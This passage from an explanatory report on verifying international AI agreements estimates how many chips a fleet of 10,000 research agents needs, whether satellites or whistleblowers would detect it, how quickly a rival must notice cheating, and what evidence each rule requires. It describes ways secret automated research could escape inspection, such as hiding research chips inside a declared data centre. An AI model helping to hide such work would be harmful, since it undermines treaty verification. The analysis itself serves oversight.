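The newest proposals try to account for everything that a known cluster does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how an operator can show that its cluster ran no undeclared work, using evidence that the operator can't tamper with. It doesn't cover how to decide whether the declared work was legal. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, treats data centres unknown to inspectors as an important problem outside its scope.

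IFP also hopes for AI inspectors that would examine a rival's confidential records, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase what they had read. None of these technologies is mature, and even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a complete verifiable data centre and to hold contests in which teams try to cheat one another's systems without getting caught.

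### A fleet of 10,000 research agents

How large would a secret site have to be to run the 10,000 automated researchers that *Superintelligence Strategy* uses as an example? The answer depends mainly on the size of the model. Producing one token takes about two operations for every parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses, and an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text, so assume that they reach 10% of that speed, and that each agent produces 50 tokens a second. One chip can then run

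10^14 / (2 × *N* × 50) agents,

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token.

| Parameters used per token | Agents per chip | Chips for 10,000 agents | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost certainly not |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably, unless the state hid it |

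The speed and efficiency figures are assumptions, not measurements of real research agents, and either could be off by a factor of several. Agents use extra computing power to read files but need less while they wait for results. The range is too wide to rely on satellites to find such a fleet.

The experiments could take more chips than the agents. If the fleet runs 1,000 experiments at once on eight H100s each, the experiments need 8,000 chips. With the middle-sized model, the whole site needs 9,000, close to the size that satellites can reliably detect. A project could stay smaller by running fewer experiments, but it would learn more slowly. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion disagree about how much computing power research needs. If it needs many large experiments, secret automated research is both slower and easier to find.

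A developer might not need a secret site. Automated research that fits on 1,000 chips would use 1% of a declared data centre with 100,000. Satellite images would show the building, and its owner could truthfully say that most of the chips were serving customers. Only monitoring inside the data centre could reveal what the 1,000 research chips were doing.

### When a project needs only computing power

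While people do most AI research, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and a rival can look for either. Scher writes that once AI can replace the experts, the project needs only computing power. This is the central difficulty for verification, because the methods governments could use today depend heavily on people.

Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 99% for a project with 500 staff and 18% for one with 20. A government would also choose its most loyal people for a small project, which would lower the chance further.

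Automation could help inspectors, because watching everything an AI does raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching everything a person does. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that developers could train models to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The training would also help only if the state behind a secret project used a model that had received it.

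Scher and colleagues argue that if a model that can substantially automate AI research already exists, a treaty has to control inference as well as training, which means more invasive inspections. Agents already do much of the leading developers' research, so a new treaty would probably have to include inference controls from the start.

### How soon a rival has to notice

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. This is longer than the original lag because the follower had relied heavily on learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could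 catch up in less than six months.

The shorter this period becomes, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. These figures depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. A treaty that limited chip production would also slow the decline.

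Even so, the example shows why slow inspections are a problem. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would take two years to register all clusters of more than 16 H100s, several months longer than Gan's main example allows. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, has the United States and China pause for five years. *Additional research for Plan A* says its authors had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

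### The evidence each definition requires

A state needs different evidence for each kind of rule. Some methods that the table lists as usable now, such as interviews and resident auditors, still need the other state's consent.

| Rule | What a rival has to establish | Usable now | Needs development | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement without approval | Who approved each step, and what the system could do without approval | Auditors, interviews, company records | Secure logs that link approvals to chip use | Proof that the approver understood the work, or that a model lacks an ability |
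| No AI-driven AI research | Whether AI helped to build a new model | Whistleblowers, interviews, auditors | Monitoring of inference on declared chips | Reliable detection of AI help on unknown chips |
| No restricted research | Which methods researchers are developing | Whistleblowers, auditors, published papers | Automated review of code and training runs | Reliable detection of small experiments on unknown chips |
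| No fully automated research | Whether people or AIs choose the experiments | Whistleblowers, spies, auditors | Inference monitoring combined with records of human decisions | A way to tell from outside who directs the research |
| No progress above a set rate | How quickly the best internal models improve | Tests of released models | Confidential tests that prove which model the developer submitted | The ability of a model whose existence is secret |
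| No training above a compute cap | Where the chips are and what they run | Satellites for large sites, sales records, inspections | Full accounting for chip use | A way to find every small cluster |

The compute cap is the easiest of these rules to check from outside. To help check a speed limit, a rival state can test released models without anyone's permission, but those tests reveal little about models that a developer keeps for its own use. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled relied on scores for unreleased models, which a foreign government would not have had.

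A rule requiring approval is much harder to check, because a company can easily produce a signed form after the fact. To catch a violation of this rule or of a ban on fully automated research, a rival state would probably need an informant inside the company or continuous access to its records.

A broader ban can be easier to verify. Scher notes that if a treaty prohibited all new training, inspectors could concentrate on distinguishing training from inference. Under ControlAI's rule, clear evidence that an AI had helped to design the next model would be enough to establish a violation, and inspectors would not have to determine how much people had contributed. A narrower rule would do less harm to useful work, but inspectors would have to understand much more about the research to enforce it.

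Better technology would make narrow rules more practical. Until it exists, IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable agreement will depend on their intelligence agencies and on intrusive measures such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that an agreement to pace AI development could then turn into an agreement to pause it.
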